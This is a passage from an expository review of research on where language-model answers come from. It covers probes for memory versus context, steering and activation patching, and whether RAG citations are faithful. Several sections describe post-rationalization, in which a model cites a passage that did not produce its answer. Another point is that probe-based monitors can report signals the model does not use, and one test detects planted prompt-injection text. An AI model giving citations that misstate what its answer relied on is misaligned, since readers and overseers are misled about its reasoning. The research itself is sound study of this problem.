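4. They test the probe on new prompts, preferably about different subjects.

The first and hardest step is labeling each answer by its origin. Nobody can look this up, so researchers have to design prompts that make the origin clear, and errors in the labels carry over to the probe.

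### Probes trained on conflicts

An early version used knowledge conflicts to label where each answer came from. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave four open models false claims that contradicted their closed-book answers, such as that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. They followed each claim with an unfinished sentence about the same fact. They labeled a completion as context if it repeated the claim and as memory if it matched the closed-book answer, and they discarded the rest.

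The researchers sorted the facts into eight groups, such as geography, religion and company products, and tested the probe on each group after training it on the others. The test sets had equal numbers of both labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best probe, for Pythia 1.4B, was right 87% of the time. It read the last token of the words that express the relation, such as "of" in "is a citizen of". A control probe that read the first token of the prompt did no better than chance, as expected, because the false claim was not yet complete.

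Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a correlation and applies only to conflicts. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that such a probe doesn't separate the origin of an answer from the resolution of a conflict. In every training prompt, the model could draw on either the page or its memory, and the label records which one it used. The probe may therefore learn signs of conflict that are absent when the page agrees with the model's memory or when the model has no relevant memory. Consistent with this objection, one of the 2024 findings was that the probe could partly predict the origin from the planted word itself, before the model had processed the question. At that point, the probe may have been detecting how strongly the claim conflicted with the model's memory.

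### Prompts with only one possible origin

Brink and colleagues built a dataset called AttriWiki, in which the model has only one place to get each answer. They did so separately for three open models, starting from 20,000 Wikipedia pages:

1. GPT-4o mini picks up to three names from each passage, such as people or places.
2. Three tests check whether the model can produce the name without seeing it in the passage. One is a plain question, one is a short dialogue in which a speaker recalls the name, and one is the passage cut off just before the name. If the model succeeds on any of the three, the name counts as known.
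3. For a known name, GPT-4o mini removes every mention of it from the passage. The model then has to recall it.
4. For an unknown name, the passage keeps the name and loses a different one, so that both kinds of passage have gaps. The model then has to read the name from the passage.
5. A cue at the end of the prompt, such as an unfinished sentence that describes the person or place, leads the model to give the name.

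The second step is deliberately broad and may discard usable examples, but it reduces the risk that a model has already memorized a name it is supposed to read from the text.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples per model. The probe's performance is measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Each F1 score combines how often the probe is right when it assigns that label with the share of that label's true cases it finds. Random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.50.

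| What the classifier reads | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text of the passage (better of two methods) | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Last layer, first token of the answer | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.835 |
| All layers, first token of the answer | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| All layers, last token of the name | 0.948 | 0.958 | 0.935 |
| All layers, last token of the name, with a small neural network | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.949 |

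The first row shows how well the origin of an answer can be predicted from the wording alone. The two text-only methods scored roughly 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording contains some clues. Words such as "countries" and "nationalities" are more common where the model had to use memory, and phrases such as "born in" are more common where it had to read the passage. These clues explain only part of the performance of the probes, which scored up to 0.96.

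The two groups also differ in the names they use, which are familiar to the model in every memory example and unfamiliar in every context example. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether a name is familiar rather than where the answer came from.

### Tests for shortcuts

Brink and colleagues tested the probe, without retraining, on two sets of ordinary questions. It was right on 92% to nearly 100% of them, depending on the model and the set. High accuracy was easy to reach on these sets, because one had no passages, so the answers could only come from memory, and the other had a passage containing the answer to every question. A rule that chose "context" whenever the prompt contained a passage, and "memory" otherwise, would have been right every time.

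Three further tests check for such shortcuts. In the first, the researchers added irrelevant passages to questions the model could answer from memory. The probe still labeled 92% of the answers as coming from memory, so it doesn't just detect that a passage is present.

In the second, the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it. The probe labeled 87.1% of these answers as coming from context. If it only detected familiar facts, it would have labeled most of them as coming from memory, so this result counts against that explanation. But it doesn't show that the labels were right, because nobody knows which source the model used. A probe that detected whether the answer appeared in the passage would have produced a similar result.

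The third test therefore placed the right answer in a passage about something else. For Llama, the logistic regression probe's accuracy fell to 72.4%, and the small neural network's fell to 54.1%, close to chance. The neural network had scored slightly better on AttriWiki, apparently by relying more on whether the name appeared in the text. The repeated name affected the logistic regression probe less, but that probe was still marked wrong in over a quarter of cases. Some of these may not be real errors, since seeing the name could have helped the model recall it.

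Brink and colleagues also compared their probe with the 2024 probe on questions with a planted false claim, the setting the older probe was made for.

| Model | Probe trained on conflicts | Probe trained on AttriWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.745 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.640 | 0.771 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.757 | 0.793 |

They conclude that training without conflicts may be preferable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that choice, because the newer probe also reads a later token and combines all the layers. The newer probe did badly on facts about companies and their products, with a macro-F1 of 0.369 for Mistral, probably because AttriWiki contains almost no such facts.

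### When the answer comes from the wrong place

A model can rely on a source that doesn't contain the answer. Brink and colleagues created two situations in which only one source had the answer. In one, the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant. In the other, the passage supplied an answer the model didn't know. They compared the model's error rates when the probe's label matched the source it needed and when it didn't.

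Errors were up to about 70% more frequent when the model needed its memory but the probe indicated context than when the probe indicated memory. When the model needed the passage but the probe indicated memory, errors were only about 30% more frequent. These increases are relative, so if 20% of answers from the right source were wrong, a 70% increase would raise the error rate to 34%.

Many answers were wrong even though they came from the right source, so a probe for origin can't replace an error detector. Answers were also classed as coming from the wrong source based on the probe's own labels, which could be mistaken. For example, an irrelevant passage might confuse a model, causing a wrong answer and unusual activity that the probe labels as context, even though the answer didn't come from the passage.

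A trained probe adds almost no computation, since the model computes its hidden states anyway. Adding a third model to the dataset cost $2.33 in fees for GPT-4o mini, and running each model took up to about ten hours on one graphics processor. But every model needs its own probe, and outsiders can't build one for a commercial model whose hidden states are unavailable. The method also works best for answers that consist of a single name. Brink and colleagues say it works poorly on text without such a clear target.

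### When memory and the page agree

The main reason to look inside the model is that a document and the model's memory may give the same answer, but in that case no one can check whether a probe's label is correct. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) approach this case by running the model with and without a document and comparing the hidden states. They assume that a model can recall a document only if it saw it in training, so they test whether the change in hidden states differs between Wikipedia passages that were probably in the training data and newer ones that probably weren't.

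Yu and colleagues' method distinguished older passages from newer ones in all nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen they tested, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.95. Measures based on the probability the model assigned to the text reached only 0.55 to 0.60. But a model may read a passage rather than recall it even if it saw it in training, and Yu and colleagues say their method doesn't certify the origin of any single answer. The labels are also uncertain, because the newer passages date from after February 2018 and models released in 2024 may have seen many of them. On a third dataset, the method did no better than chance. It may partly detect some other difference between older and newer articles.

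A single label may also be wrong because an answer could come from both memory and context. A model could read the year from the page and also recall it, and each would make the answer more probable. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) measures the contributions of memory and context separately while the model writes an explanation. The internal patterns for the two hardly overlapped, and they stayed nearly the same when recomputed from different samples. With the most informative contexts, both contributions were strong, so the context did not simply suppress memory.

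### Why decoding a property doesn't show that the model uses it

A successful probe shows that hidden states contain information about a property, but not that the model's answer depends on that information. In a model with thousands of numbers per token, a probe can extract many things that the model doesn't use in its next step.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a probe can be highly accurate even when the network has learned nothing. In a simulation, they fed points on a square through a network with random weights and trained a probe to recover each point's position. When the network's output had about 100 numbers, the probe was nearly perfect. Accuracy alone therefore can't establish what a model has learned to represent. Their other experiments used image models, so the result doesn't show that probes for an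 answer's origin are misleading.

To test whether a model uses information in its hidden state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the answer changes. Most such interventions change the state along a direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across its numbers.

Several earlier experiments changed a model's choice between context and memory in this way. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (*Competition of Mechanisms*, 2024) traced how recalling a fact competes with copying a false one from the prompt, and found places in the model where an intervention controls the strength of this competition. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, 2025) reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia, but found that components were much less specialized in Llama 3.1 8B. Minder, Du and colleagues (*Controllable Context Sensitivity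 and the Knob Behind It*, 2024) fine-tuned models to follow instructions to use or ignore the context. They found a single direction in one layer that switches between the two, even in versions without the fine-tuning. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many simpler features. Adding features linked to one source and removing those linked to the other controlled the answer about 10% better than earlier methods of editing hidden states.

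Successful steering doesn't establish how the model normally works. The intervention may be larger than any change that occurs in ordinary use, or may affect the output through a pathway the unedited model doesn't use.

### Exchanging values between matched prompts

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept a false claim the same and changed only its stated authority. One prompt included the sentence "The grass is definitely purple," and another included "an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." The model then had to choose the color of grass from 12 colors. Models usually followed the confident claim and usually ignored the rumor.

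To find a direction for authority, the researchers used prompts in which the claim was true, so there was no conflict. At each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for low-authority prompts from the average for high-authority prompts. They first used this direction for ordinary steering in Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding it to low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the false claim from 14% to 76%. But this required adding four times the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, and such an exaggerated push leaves the question open.

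The main experiment used only values that occur naturally:

1. Take two prompts that make the same false claim, one with high authority and one with low.
2. Measure how far each prompt's hidden state lies along the authority direction, which gives one number per prompt.
3. Give the low-authority prompt the number from the high-authority one, and leave everything else in its hidden state unchanged.
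4. Repeat this at eight layers and record the answer.
5. Do the reverse for the high-authority prompt.

If the direction plays a part in the model's choice, the low-authority prompt should now lead it to follow the claim more often, and the high-authority prompt less often. The measure adds the two changes and divides them by the original gap:

gap closure = (rise for low authority + fall for high authority) / (high-authority rate − low-authority rate)

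Gap closure was 68% for Qwen, 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30% for OLMo 2 7B, and exchanges along random directions had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues therefore say that the exchange reproduces 30% to 68% of the effect of authority. But the formula adds the changes in both prompts, so a complete exchange of behavior would score 200%. Suppose a model follows the claim 90% of the time with high authority and 10% with low. If the exchange moves each rate 27 points toward the other, gap closure is 54/80, or about 68%, but each rate has moved only a third of the way. Most of the effect of authority must therefore depend on activity that the exchange doesn't change.

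The evidence is also stronger for some models than for others. The result for Qwen was clear when compared with control directions chosen to resemble the model's natural variation more closely. The effect in Llama was only 1.2 times that of the best such control, and the difference for OLMo was marginal.

### Whether a direction works on another task

A monitor for deployed systems would need a direction that works on subjects its designers didn't anticipate. Shih and colleagues tested this with questions about what objects are made of. They again used Qwen and exchanged values between matched prompts, but this time they took the direction from a different task.

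| Task tested | Direction from the same task | Direction from the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 57% | 9% |
| Colors | 74% | 21% |

On materials, the best control direction closed 4% of the gap, so little of the color direction's effect carried over to the new task. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the materials direction but inserted values measured on color questions, which closed 68% of the gap. The values seem to mean much the same in both tasks, but the model represents them along different directions. Values from individual prompts worked no better than the average for high or low authority, so the experiment gives no evidence that they carried information beyond whether authority was high or low.

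Adding up to three more directions at each layer made the exchange much more powerful. But directions the researchers fitted to shuffled authority labels often did as well or better, so the additional directions influence the choice between context and memory without being specific to authority. A researcher who tested only for influence could easily have mistaken them for authority directions.

### Near-perfect decoding with almost no effect

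The gap between what can be decoded from the model's activity and what the model uses was clearest for facts about states and countries. A direction from one of these subjects distinguished high from low authority in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Stated authority changed the model's behavior by 0.45 to 0.49, but exchanging values along this direction changed it by at most 0.014 one way and 0.038 the other. These exchanges changed only one layer at a time. In the color task, a single-layer exchange had a smaller effect than a repeated exchange, so a repeated exchange might have had a larger effect here too.

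Another result from the same experiment doesn't have this weakness. When the researchers added redundant statements to the prompt, such as that each place is itself, the effect of authority on the answers fell from 0.45 to 0.12 for countries and from 0.49 to 0.07 for states. A probe could still read the claim's authority nearly perfectly. A monitor using this probe would therefore have reported the same authority with or without the added statements, even though the model's answers mostly stopped depending on it when they were added.

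Other experiments found similar gaps between the information present in a model and the information that affects its answers. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that, in models that process both images and text, the credibility of news brands could be decoded from many layers, but only layers 19 to 21 formed the representation that affected the model's judgment. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found the same gap in behavior. Qwen3.5-27B could identify which source had the better record, but this record changed its choices by less than one percentage point.

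### From origin to doubt

A probe for origin estimates where an answer came from, not how much the model doubts it. If the AttriWiki probe gives a 0.95 probability that the answer 1936 came from the web page, 0.95 is the probe's certainty about the origin. The model could have copied the year from a page it represents as unreliable or from one it represents as authoritative, and the label would be "context" either way.

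The same confusion can arise with memory. *LLM Microscope* (2025) scores how much the parts of a model thought to store facts change its predictions, and hypothesizes that higher scores go with greater confidence. That may hold on average, but a model can draw entirely on memory and still be unsure, as in the closed-book answer about the bridge.

Some probes come closer to detecting doubt about a source. Zhao and colleagues trained one to distinguish passages that contradict a model's memory from passages that agree with it, and it worked best in the middle layers. A system would need this comparison to detect that the page and its memory give different years for the bridge. But a conflict doesn't show whether the model doubts the passage or its memory. The contradicting passages were made by swapping a name in ordinary passages, so the probe may partly have detected text that no longer fit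 together.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) test most directly whether a model's activity registers a flaw in the evidence. They gave models a workplace conversation in which four sources estimate the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagrees with the others and describes a study. In some versions, the study's statistics are impossible, such as a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from 2,400 customers, when a margin that small would require a sample of millions.

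When asked to review that claim alone, all six models named this flaw at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, they mostly gave the source as much weight as they did when its statistics were valid. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate moved 67% of the way from the other sources toward the dissenting one when that source's statistics were impossible, and 68% when they were valid. Some other flaws were harder to find. The models rarely noticed an impossible result from a marketing experiment, even when they reviewed it alone.

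Pradhan and Goley then trained probes on one subject and tested them on another, using two open models with 32 billion parameters. The table shows the average scores, where 0.50 is chance.

| Property | Qwen 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid or impossible statistics, claim alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Valid or impossible statistics, four sources | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Suitable or unsuitable method, four sources | 0.83 | 0.92 |

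With four sources in the prompt, the probes could detect whether the description of the study sounded appropriate, but not whether its numbers were possible. Interventions on Qwen showed that the description also affected the model's estimate, especially when no other source agreed. The model therefore seems to represent and use how appropriate a study sounds without checking whether its numbers are possible. Its internal activity could still contain information about the numbers in a form these probes can't detect.

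The scores in the first row overstate how useful such a probe would be, because a probe that gets every case backwards still separates the two groups and receives a perfect score. The probes trained on public health got every case backwards when tested on two business subjects. Anyone applying a probe to a new subject would need labeled examples to know which result meant "impossible".

None of these methods yet measures how much a model doubts a document or its own memory. Even a probe that reliably detected impossible statistics would measure a property of the source, and a model can detect a flaw in a source without giving that source less weight. SABER's predictors learn from an answer key, so even a well-founded estimate may differ from the model's own doubt. To train a probe for doubt, researchers would need examples where they already know how much the model doubts each source. The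 model's own reports could provide these labels only if they were accurate, because the probe would learn any errors in them.

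## Does a citation show that the model used the source?

People who use a commercial model usually can't read its hidden states, but they can often see its citations. Many RAG systems number the retrieved passages and tell the model to put a passage number after each statement. A reader may assume that the statement came from the cited passage, but the citation may show only that the passage agrees with the statement.

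### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate these two meanings. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The document is one of those the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

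A reader can open a document to check whether it supports an answer, but whether the model used the document depends on what happened inside the model. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model recalls the answer from memory and then looks for a document that matches, it may cite the same document. The output is then identical and the citation is still correct, but it is unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this second process post-rationalization. It can also produce an incorrect citation, because the nightlife document mentions Berlin too and the model may cite it instead.

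Some systems write the answer first and then search for a document to cite. Their citations cannot be faithful, because the document is found too late to affect the answer. Wallat and colleagues studied a system that is more likely to cite faithfully, in which the model reads the documents before it answers and writes the citations itself.

They also propose two signs of a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or turn to other evidence, such as its memory. If someone adds irrelevant text to the prompt, the model should keep citing the same documents as long as its statement stays the same. Their experiment tests only the second sign, because testing the first directly would require a better understanding of how the model reaches its answer.

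### Moving a citation with a few words

The experiment used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG, and 1,444 real questions that Wikipedia can answer. It had four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them. Its citations attach to short phrases, such as "Carl Weathers" in an answer about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.
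2. The researchers add the cited phrase to the end of a different document. In one case, this was a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in the prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for the same phrase.

A name at the end of a passage about Nixon is not evidence of who played Apollo Creed, so a model that cites the passage for that name has probably matched words without regard to meaning. The researchers altered three kinds of document.

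| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase appeared again in the answer | Model cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages cover only cases where the phrase appeared again, because otherwise there was no matching citation to compare. The abstract's statement that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is easy to misread. It means that for 273 of the 476 repeated phrases, the model cited a document that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. The figure is not an estimate of how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. The model also cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered document without dropping the others.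 In the *Rocky* example, it also cited two of the original passages, and those citations may have been faithful.

In a longer version of the study, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) checked whether the altered documents might really contain the answer. In each of the 273 cases behind the 57% figure, they gave the model only the altered document. It produced the phrase again in 57 cases. When they gave it only the documents it had originally cited, it did so in 111. The altered documents were therefore worse evidence, as intended. But the model also failed to reproduce the phrase in most cases with the original documents, so its answers were unstable with either set.

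### A replication with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and found lower rates. They planted four consecutive words from the model's answer in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. For example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead of the article about Ledger, which was still in the prompt.

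They also asked how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the four planted words. For passages that the answer had not cited, the rate is zero, because the model always chose its most probable token, so removing the words restores the original prompt and the original answer. The control matters much more for passages that the answer had already cited for another sentence. If any citation to the passage counts, the model cited these passages in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words, but it would have cited them in 100% of cases without the words, so the high rate is not evidence of post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, planting the words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

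The main results cover four sets of questions and only passages that the model had not cited before.

| Question set | Source of passages | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% |

Several differences could explain why these rates are so far below 57%. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original, whereas Command R+ could cite both. They also counted every case, even those where the planted words didn't appear in the new answer. The models also differ in training, not just size, so the two studies don't show whether larger models are worse.

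Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers, and for one agent also search steps, but never citations. None of the three cited more faithfully than the original model. R-Search did slightly worse on all four sets, but only its drop of 3.0 percentage points on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so a smaller improvement is possible. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages instead of running their own searches, as they normally would.

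Neither study shows directly that the answers came from memory. The article about Ledger may have caused the answer both times, and only the citation was wrong. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage contains the claim's words, and that their prompt told the model to answer using only the passages. A model that cites the altered passage may be trying to follow that instruction. In the Joker example, the words "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a text about the Joker could even count as weak support. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

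### What triggers a citation inside the model

If the model cites by matching words, its internal activity should show which words matter. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for these words in Llama 3.1 8B using simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant sentence that had the same structure and about the same number of tokens. They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

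After the answer, the model can either open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a period. The researchers measured its preference as the raw score of the bracket minus the raw score of the period. They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other, one location at a time. If copying a value from the relevant run makes the model want to cite an irrelevant document, that location helps control the decision. They scored each location as follows:

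score = (patched preference − irrelevant preference) / (relevant preference − irrelevant preference)

Suppose the preference is +4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If patching one location in the irrelevant run raises the preference to 0, the score is 4/8 = 0.5, meaning the patch restores half the difference.

The decision depended on many parts of the network. In the first layer, the model processes the word "Uganda" in the document, and later layers pass the result on to the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet copying the values at its word "Uganda" from one run to the other was enough to restore the citation or remove it. The model seems to mark the country as one that the document also mentions. Components in the middle layers then add to this signal. Disrupting one of them could remove more than 60% of the preference for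 citing, but no single component could restore most of it.

van Dort and Heuss had expected the model's representation of the answer, here Kampala, to be central if the model cites a document because it took the answer from there. It was not among the most decisive parts. They conclude that the model may decide whether to cite through a shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer. The separation is not complete, since they also found a cluster of effects at the answer's last tokens in the late layers. Some effect there is inevitable, because the model chooses between the bracket and the period at that position.

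They could also change the citations without much effect on the answers. Strengthening the components that favor citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no change in how often the answer was right. Weakening another set of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. But strengthening the first set on all the questions also led the model to cite more irrelevant documents, so these components seem to control how readily the model cites, and not only whether it recognizes a good source.

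The study covers one model with 8 billion parameters, and the patching used only questions about single facts, with one document per prompt. The researchers also limited the patching to questions with the same wording pattern and a clear preference in each run. They did test the components on 6,808 harder questions that require several documents, but strengthening the components by 20% raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. The choice of documents also limits the result, because only the relevant sentence names the country in the question, and matching the country is enough to tell it from the irrelevant one. Testing a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would show whether the model checks more than the country.

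### Measuring influence over many passages

Another way to find out which sources a model used is to ignore its citations and measure each source's influence directly. The simplest method, leave-one-out, applies the removal test to each source in turn and records how much the probability of the original statement falls. If each sentence counts as a source, a prompt with 98 sentences needs 98 extra runs.

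*ContextCite* needs fewer. It removes many sources at once and works out their separate effects from the results:

1. It draws a random subset of the sources, keeping each one with a probability of one half.
2. It computes p, the model's probability of the original statement when the prompt contains only that subset. The model doesn't have to write a new answer.
3. It repeats this for several dozen subsets.
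4. It fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the statement from the sources present:

ln[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i is in the subset and 0 if not, and d is the number of sources. The weight wᵢ is the estimated influence of source i. Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit. The fitting method, LASSO, sets small weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 subsets were enough.

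*ContextCite* did as well as or better than several alternatives at finding sources whose removal made the statement less likely, in tests of question answering and summarization with two small models. One alternative used the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it produces a new one. This alternative did nearly as well as *ContextCite* for one model but poorly for the other.

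Measuring influence can also help check support. In one test, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B only the sources that most influenced its answer and asked whether they showed that the answer was correct. The model's probability of "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones much better than it did when the model saw the whole context. In tests of prompt injection, *ContextCite* ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

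### When two passages say the same thing

Leave-one-out fails when sources repeat each other. Suppose the web page and a newspaper article both give 1936 as the year the bridge opened, and either one is enough to make the model answer 1936. The probabilities are again invented.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of 1936 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Web page only | 0.80 |
| Newspaper article only | 0.80 |
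| Both | 0.80 |

When both passages are in the prompt, removing either one doesn't change the probability of the answer, so leave-one-out gives each an influence of zero. But removing both lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.10, so together the passages do influence the answer.

*ContextCite* does better here because some of its random subsets contain neither passage. If we fit its linear model to the four rows without LASSO, each passage gets a weight of 1.79. The fitted model predicts a probability of 0.62 with one passage and 0.91 with both, but the true value is 0.80 in each case. The error arises because a sum of separate effects can't represent the fact that either passage alone is enough.

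More copies make the problem worse. With five passages that all give 1936, each passage makes a difference only when the other four are absent, which happens in one subset out of 16. Its weight falls to 0.22, and LASSO may set it to zero. Five news sites that carry the same agency report could therefore all appear to have little influence on an answer that depends entirely on that report.

Shapley values are another way to divide the credit. They average how much a passage changes the result over every order in which the passages could enter the prompt. In the two-passage example, whichever passage comes first raises the probability by 0.70 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.35. But an exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of passages, or 1,024 subsets for ten documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that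 this is feasible only for small numbers of documents. One step of the paper's method also assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper describes as unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

Such overlap is common. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. For half of the questions where another page repeated the fact needed for the answer, the top five search results included both pages. Tests of attribution methods may leave out such cases. One procedure for building test questions keeps a question only if removing a particular part of the page clearly affects the answer. It kept 78 of 115 questions whose key fact appeared once, but only 11 of 30 whose key fact was repeated.

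### Influence without a citation

A document can also affect an answer without being cited. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) built a system that compares a model's citations with the results of leave-one-out removal. In one case they describe in detail, Qwen 2.5 3B received ten documents and was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two documents that human annotators had marked as the evidence, so its citations got a perfect score.

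The researchers then removed each of the ten documents in turn. By their measure, seven documents the model had not cited influenced the output, and one of the two it had cited had only a weak influence. They suggest that passages about other American filmmakers may have made "American" a more likely answer. If the measure is right, the answer's citations received a perfect score even though they left out most of the documents that shaped it.

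The measure can't bear that much weight, however. It combines two changes, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

influence = 0.8 × change in the words of the answer + 0.2 × change in the citations

The score compares words, so it can't distinguish a new conclusion from a new phrasing. "Yes" and "Both were American" have no words in common, so switching between them counts as a complete change of answer. The cutoff for an influential document is normally the median of the ten scores, so at least half of the documents count as influential, however small their effects. Here the average score was 0.97 out of 1, so the two documents below the cutoff must have averaged more than 0.8. Even the cited document with "weak" influence therefore had a high score. Removing almost anything seems to have made the model rewrite its answer. Removing a passage about an unrelated subject would show how much of this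 was a reaction to any change in the prompt.

The case does show that a perfect citation score and the removal test can disagree, but not how often. Faizan and Alharthi ran their system on 7,405 questions but skipped the removal step in that run because it would have required about 11 times as much computation.

### Which of two agreeing documents gets the citation

When several documents support the same claim, the model has to choose which to cite, and a document's layout can affect the choice. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, had GPT-5.4 answer everyday questions by searching the web. From the results, they selected 113 pairs of documents that appeared to support the same fact, and a human reviewer later confirmed 103 of them. They then had the model write its final answer again under four conditions, keeping the rest of each conversation fixed. They varied whether one document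 in the pair appeared as continuous prose or with headings and lists, and whether it appeared above or below the other.

The structured version received about half a citation more per answer than the prose version, which averaged 2.7. The other document in the pair lost almost no citations, and the total number of citations didn't rise. About half of the extra citations were for the fact supported by both documents. It is less clear whether structure makes a document more likely to be cited at all, because the 4.5-percentage-point rise in that rate could be chance. Another model wrote both versions, and they differed in wording as well as layout, so the headings and lists may not be the only cause.

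A document's position in the search results mattered much less than it first appeared to. In the original answers, the model cited 85.1% of documents that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place, but search engines put better pages first. When Selvam and Ghosh moved the same document above its competitor, the chance that the model cited it rose by only 7.9 percentage points, and a separate test on 56 other pairs found no difference.

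They also repeated some of the runs with nothing changed. The model switched between citing the document and not citing it 15% of the time. Researchers who alter a document and run the model once under each condition may therefore mistake some of this random variation for an effect of the change. Khan and Bhuyan avoided the problem by always taking the most probable token.

Selvam and Ghosh measured which documents the model cited, not which ones it relied on. The structured version may have influenced the answer more, or it may have been easier to cite. Either way, citation counts are a poor measure of how much each source contributed, since they can change while the facts in the documents stay the same.

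### What a citation is good for

A citation still gives the reader a document to check. If the document names Berlin as the capital of Germany, it supports the answer whether the model read the name there or already knew it. The reader can also check who published the document, when, and on what evidence, which helps resolve source doubt in a way that a confidence score can't.

Checking support automatically is harder. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human judgments of whether cited evidence supports an answer. No scorer was close to the best on all the datasets. One model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, reached an AUROC of 0.90 on short claims but only 0.53, close to chance, on one set of long answers. A simpler measure of text similarity reached 0.91 on those long answers.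 Prompting a large language model to judge support avoided the worst failures, but it cost about 100 times as much and was not always the best method. A high automatic score for citation correctness therefore means little unless someone has tested the scorer on similar answers.

A correct citation isn't enough for some purposes. If the bridge authority finds that its web page gave the wrong year, the operator of a RAG system may want to find every answer that the page affected. A search for citations to the page could miss answers that were influenced by the page but don't cite it. It could also return answers that the model would have given without the page.

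If a reader only wants to know whether a claim is true, an unfaithful citation can be better evidence than a faithful one. If the model recalled 1932 and then found a page with the same year, its memory and the page both support 1932. If it copied the year from the page, the page is the only evidence. The agreement is weaker evidence if the model learned the year from that page, or a copy of it, during training. It is also weaker if the model looked for a page that matched its memory and passed over others that gave 1936, because the reader sees only the page that agreed.

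## Can a model say what its answer depended on, and what it is unsure about?

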